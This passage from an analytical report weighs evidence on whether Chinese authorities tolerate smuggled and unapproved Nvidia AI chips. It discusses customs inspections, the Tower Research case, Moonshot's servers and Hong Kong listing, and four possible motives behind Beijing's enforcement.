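Only one of the three people said that officers had gone on to look for smuggled high-end chips, a category that includes Blackwells. Tom's Hardware's *China issues port crackdown on all Nvidia AI chip imports, says report* predicted that the campaign would hit the trade in second-hand A100s and H100s, which underground workshops were repairing by the hundreds each month. Everything public about the campaign comes from the Financial Times's sources. The Tom's Hardware article relied on that newspaper for its account of the inspections, and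 so did Reuters, which could not immediately verify the report, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Steps Up Customs Crackdown on Nvidia AI Chips*.

Customs has not published any results, and it is unclear how long the inspections lasted. The inspections did not end the trade. H200s were still arriving by indirect routes a year later, AsiaOne reported, and sellers were offering Blackwell servers.

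### Seizures, fines and prosecutions

Tower Research Capital, a New York trading firm, is the only company the Financial Times named as a target of the new checks. Customs was investigating whether Tower had accurately declared $17 million of equipment it brought into China, including customised processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *New York firm faces China investigation over $17M advanced trading hardware smuggling*. The equipment was at the Shanghai Futures Exchange, where Tower allegedly used it to trade faster. Officials told the firm to leave it in the server room until they had finished, but did not seize it. Tower faced possible fines and criminal charges, and nobody has reported the outcome.

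Tower's equipment was for trading, and neither newspaper account identifies any of it as Nvidia AI chips. The case still shows how customs could act against a Blackwell server. Officers who suspect a false declaration can investigate hardware that is already running in a data centre, whether or not the product is banned. The loan for the Qingyang servers alone was larger than the value of Tower's equipment.

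Chinese customs does seize graphics chips. Zuhair's *Chinese Customs Intercepts GPU Smuggling Attempt, Capturing 44 “Refurbished” GPUs* describes an inspection that uncovered 44 used GPUs that the smugglers meant to sell as new. The article attributes such smuggling to tax evasion and mentions people who hid processors in a false belly or under a car engine. If seizures this small reach the press, a seizure of AI servers worth millions of dollars probably would too, unless officials wanted to keep it quiet.

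No such case has surfaced in the fourteen months since the port inspections became public. Some may have gone unnoticed, because a local customs office can fine an importer without announcing it and Chinese courts now publish fewer of their judgments than before.

Some state institutions have bought restricted chips openly. Reuters found procurement records showing that four Chinese universities had acquired Super Micro servers with restricted Nvidia chips within about a year. Beihang University in Beijing announced in March 2026 that it had bought a workstation with four A100s, and a July 2025 notice from Harbin Institute of Technology recorded a system with eight. Washington has blacklisted both universities, which have close ties to the Chinese military. The quantities are tiny, and the A100s could have entered China before the US restricted them in 2022. But the universities probably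 would not have published the purchases if they had expected trouble from Chinese officials.

Customs has been stricter with chips that arrive through legal channels. All About Industries' *Nvidia As A Pawn in the Chip Dispute H200 in China* describes the January 2026 order to keep out the H200 as a de facto import ban. The same week, officials told some technology companies that they would approve H200 purchases only in special cases, such as research projects with universities, according to The Information, as summarised by the German broadcaster DW (2026). These measures stopped deliveries, but no report describes a penalty for a company that had placed an order.

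### Moonshot, its suppliers and its listing

In September 2026 the CAC was investigating Moonshot over a complaint from Anthropic, which had accused seven Chinese companies of secretly passing their customers' requests to Claude and collecting the answers. Anthropic attributed about 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, including almost 300,000 requests in ten days from 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If the accusation is true, text that Kimi users typed may have reached an American company.

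The CAC summoned all seven companies but soon concentrated on Moonshot and DeepSeek, whose conduct Anthropic had described in more detail. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) summarises this account from The Information and adds that officials had questioned staff at both companies. By 22 September, the officials had not decided on a penalty.

The news of this investigation came twelve days after The Next Web covered Anthropic's complaint. So the CAC will question a leading developer in response to an American accusation, at least when Chinese users' data are involved. On 22 July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of using restricted chips, but by early December nobody had reported that a Chinese agency had asked the company about them. The CAC could have asked, since it led the 2025 effort to stop companies buying from Nvidia. It may have done so privately, perhaps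 in the same interviews.

No one has reported action against Alibaba either, or against Lingmeixin, which owns the Qingyang servers, or the bank and seller involved in that purchase. The two firms that reportedly supplied Blackwells for K3 remain unnamed, so outsiders would have trouble recognising a case against them.

Moonshot's planned Hong Kong listing gives Beijing another way to punish the company besides a customs case. Moonshot filed confidentially in early September and hopes to raise $3 billion, but the timing depends on regulators' approval, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot Files Confidential Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Regulators have already used their power over the listing. The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* reports that Moonshot first had to dismantle a corporate structure built around an overseas holding company.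 That demand concerned ownership, and there is no sign that officials have attached any condition about chips.

The listing seems to be going ahead. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Moonshot was considering selling shares in Shanghai as well, because it needed cash and many companies were already waiting to list in Hong Kong. A company that feared punishment over its chips would have reason to avoid the extra scrutiny of a mainland exchange. State-owned China Mobile was among Moonshot's recent investors. When the Qingyang documents came out in November, Stan still gave early 2027 as the planned listing date. These signs suggest that Moonshot is not in serious trouble with Beijing, though regulators could delay an application without explaining why.

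### What would count as tolerance

Officials tolerate a trade if they know about it, could stop it and choose not to. A lack of reported cases does not show any of this.

Chinese authorities very probably know about the trade. Dealers have advertised restricted servers openly, and universities have published their purchases. Customs import records also show unusually expensive servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia. Officers may not have known which chips were inside a machine, but they had reason to check because the prices were so high.

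It is less certain that officials had grounds to stop it, because no known Chinese rule names Blackwell. If an importer declares a server accurately and pays the tax, an officer who clears it is applying the published law. Officials are being lenient only if they ignore a false declaration, unpaid tax or an internal order to keep the chips out.

Nobody has published an instruction to leave certain developers alone, or described a case that officers dropped after learning who the customer was. Either would be good evidence that the authorities chose to tolerate unapproved chips. Without such evidence, the motives below are inferences from what officials allowed and what they blocked.

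| Explanation | Who proposes it | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Officials let leading developers use unapproved chips so that they can catch up with US rivals | Unnamed people, according to Tom's Hardware | Chips for frontier training get in by any available route, and enforcement spares the leading developers |
| Officials want to stop bulk purchases that take orders from Chinese chipmakers | No named proponent; it follows from Beijing's industrial policy | Large orders fail, while small ones get through whoever the buyer is |
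| Officials lack the means or coordination to stop the trade | No named proponent | Enforcement varies between agencies and provinces, and chips get in where checks are weak |
| Officials withhold approvals as leverage over Washington | Two US analysts, commenting on the H200 in January 2026 | Approvals follow American concessions |

### Helping developers catch up

Tom's Hardware reported the theory that Chinese authorities deliberately turned a "blind eye" to unapproved chips in a single sentence and named no one who holds it. The analysts in Feng attribute a similar motive to Beijing, calling the limited H200 permissions a "middle-ground solution" to the shortage of chips for frontier training. But they were discussing chips that Beijing had agreed to admit, and a government can license some imports without tolerating unapproved ones.

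The H200 permissions favoured training and reportedly included DeepSeek, which supports the idea that Beijing wants its best developers to train on Nvidia chips.

The stockpile in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with the theory. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting there are enough for thirty clusters that could each pretrain K3 in about a month. If helping developers catch up were the priority, officials could admit more of those chips. They would be cheaper than smuggled Blackwells, and Chinese companies could use them without risking US penalties.

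The objection still leaves room for a narrower version of the theory, that Beijing may want a few developers to train on the best chips while everyone else buys Chinese. High prices on the unofficial market have roughly this effect, whether or not anyone planned it. At October's asking price, a Blackwell chip and its share of the server cost about $370,000, while Epoch AI assumes $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT. Blackwell therefore costs more than eighteen times as much for 4.5 to 7 times the computing performance, which makes little sense except for work that Chinese chips do badly, such as training a frontier model.

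The Qingyang lease would fit this version if Moonshot was really the tenant. Zhongguancun Bank's loan is harder to interpret, because the bank accepted servers as security despite the risk that customs might confiscate them. It may have been confident that officials would leave the servers alone, it may have seen import papers that looked sound, or it may never have asked where the machines came from.

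### Protecting large orders

If Beijing is worried about Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers losing orders, officials would probably be strict about large legal sales of Nvidia chips and care fairly little about a few hundred smuggled ones.

The 2025 inspections targeted two chips that Chinese companies had bought or planned to buy in large numbers. A crackdown made sense once officials thought Chinese companies could supply a substitute. According to the Financial Times, senior officials had concluded that domestic chips compared well with the models Nvidia made for China. China was also aiming to triple its output of advanced semiconductors in 2026 to meet the demand Nvidia would leave.

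The treatment of the H200 fits the aim of protecting Chinese chipmakers' sales even better. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, according to Reuters' sources cited by DW, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. Beijing blocked most of these orders and later let several large companies have about 10,000 chips each. Chinese chipmakers would also have lost few sales to the exception for university research. The Qingyang purchase of 256 chips and the loan that paid for it were far too small to matter to Huawei.

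But the small flows add up. Epoch AI's estimates imply that unapproved chips with the processing power of about 500,000 H100s entered China in 2025. Huawei's entire output for 2026 is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. Officials who cared only about market share would have reason to worry about a trade of this size. They might still judge that the trade takes few orders from Huawei, because prices are high and many buyers want chips that Huawei can't match.

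Another difficulty is that Huawei already has more customers than it can supply, so an H200 admitted today would not take a sale from it this year. Beijing may be thinking about later years, when Chinese output has grown and developers who have built their software around Nvidia would be reluctant to switch. James made a related point about the August deliveries, writing in that article's headline that it was "already too late for Nvidia" because domestic chips had cornered the market.

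Customs also extended its checks to smuggled high-end chips, according to the Financial Times's single source, though a concern about bulk sales alone would not have required this. Officers may have done so because their teams were already at the ports, or because a rule that applied only to legal chips would have rewarded smugglers.

### Agencies with different priorities

China's restrictions on Nvidia chips involve the CAC, customs, the NDRC and probably the industry ministry, but none of them is clearly responsible for checking what is in a private data centre. A city that has spent money on a computing hub wants tenants, so its officials gain little by asking where a tenant's servers came from.

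Qingyang shows how this could happen. The NDRC, the CAC, the industry ministry and the national energy administration jointly approved the network of computing hubs in 2022, so the agencies that restrict Nvidia chips also approved the hub where the B300s reportedly are. But approving a hub does not mean they inspected the servers in it. Financial regulators would have overseen the bank loan, and they have no known role in the chip restrictions.

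Other signs of poor coordination include uncertainty over where the rule on state-funded data centres applied and, in January 2026, over whether the H200 order covered purchases companies had already made.

A lack of means is a less convincing explanation. Customs kept hundreds of thousands of H200s out of the mainland and investigated one trading firm's equipment in Shanghai. It also worked with the CAC at the ports in 2025, so the two can cooperate when someone senior wants them to. Stopping a known stockpile at the Hong Kong border is much easier than finding 32 servers among the ordinary machines that enter China every day. But once foreign reporters had found the Qingyang documents, the authorities had a city, an owner and a lender to start from. Bloomberg published its report only on 10 November, so they may have started investigating since.

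This explanation fits the smuggled chips better than the legal ones. Poor coordination might delay an approval, but it would not by itself produce permissions that distinguish between training and inference or require most of a company's chips to stay outside the mainland, conditions that officials had evidently thought about.

### Bargaining with Washington

Reva Goujon, a strategist at the research firm Rhodium Group, argued in January that Beijing wanted bigger concessions on US technology controls before President Trump's visit, then expected in April. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, thought Beijing saw Washington as desperate to sell AI chips and therefore open to pressure. Both comments are about the H200 and appear in the DW article.

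The sums involved made this plausible. Reuters' sources put the price of an H200 at $27,000, so orders for two million were worth $54 billion. Washington's 25 percent share would have been $13.5 billion. Beijing was denying money to Nvidia and the US government by withholding permission.

Events since January have given less support to the argument that Beijing was bargaining. Trump visited in May, and Beijing offered its first limited permissions in July, but Feng's analysts attributed them to the shortage of training chips, not to any concession from Washington. Beijing was still holding back most of the chips in November. Nvidia then stopped shipping them, which AsiaOne said raised doubts about the whole licensing arrangement, and Washington tightened its rules on remote access the same week. Ten months of refusals had gained Beijing little from Washington, though officials may have tried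 to bargain and failed.

David Sacks, who handled AI policy at the White House, argued that selling chips like the H200 to China would hurt Nvidia's Chinese competitors by weakening their drive to catch up. The same argument gave Beijing a reason to refuse the chips, whatever Washington offered, if it wanted to build up those competitors.

Leverage also does little to explain the unapproved trade. Beijing can offer to admit licensed H200s in exchange for concessions, but it can't openly bargain over B300s, which the US forbids anyone to send to China. At most, smuggled and rented Blackwells would make it easier for Beijing to hold out, because leading developers could keep training models during talks.

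### How far the motives overlap

These explanations can all be partly true, because they concern different decisions. The NDRC's handling of the H200 looks deliberate, and protecting large orders explains it best. The shortage of good Chinese chips made an exception for training necessary. Bargaining may have affected the timing.

The simplest explanation for how authorities have treated Blackwell chips is that published law does not ban them, local officials have little reason to look for them, and most buyers are too small or too desperate to threaten Huawei. This explanation does not require a secret policy, whereas Tom's Hardware's theory requires officials to have recognised that developers like Moonshot were using the chips and decided to let them continue. The CAC's investigation of Moonshot shows that the company has no general immunity, but an agency could be strict about user data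 and still tolerate unapproved chips.

Two future decisions would help distinguish between the motives. If Beijing released the Hong Kong stockpile soon after an American concession, Goujon and McGuire would look right after all. If customs prosecuted the dealers behind the Qingyang servers but not their customer, that would be the best evidence so far that officials were protecting a developer.
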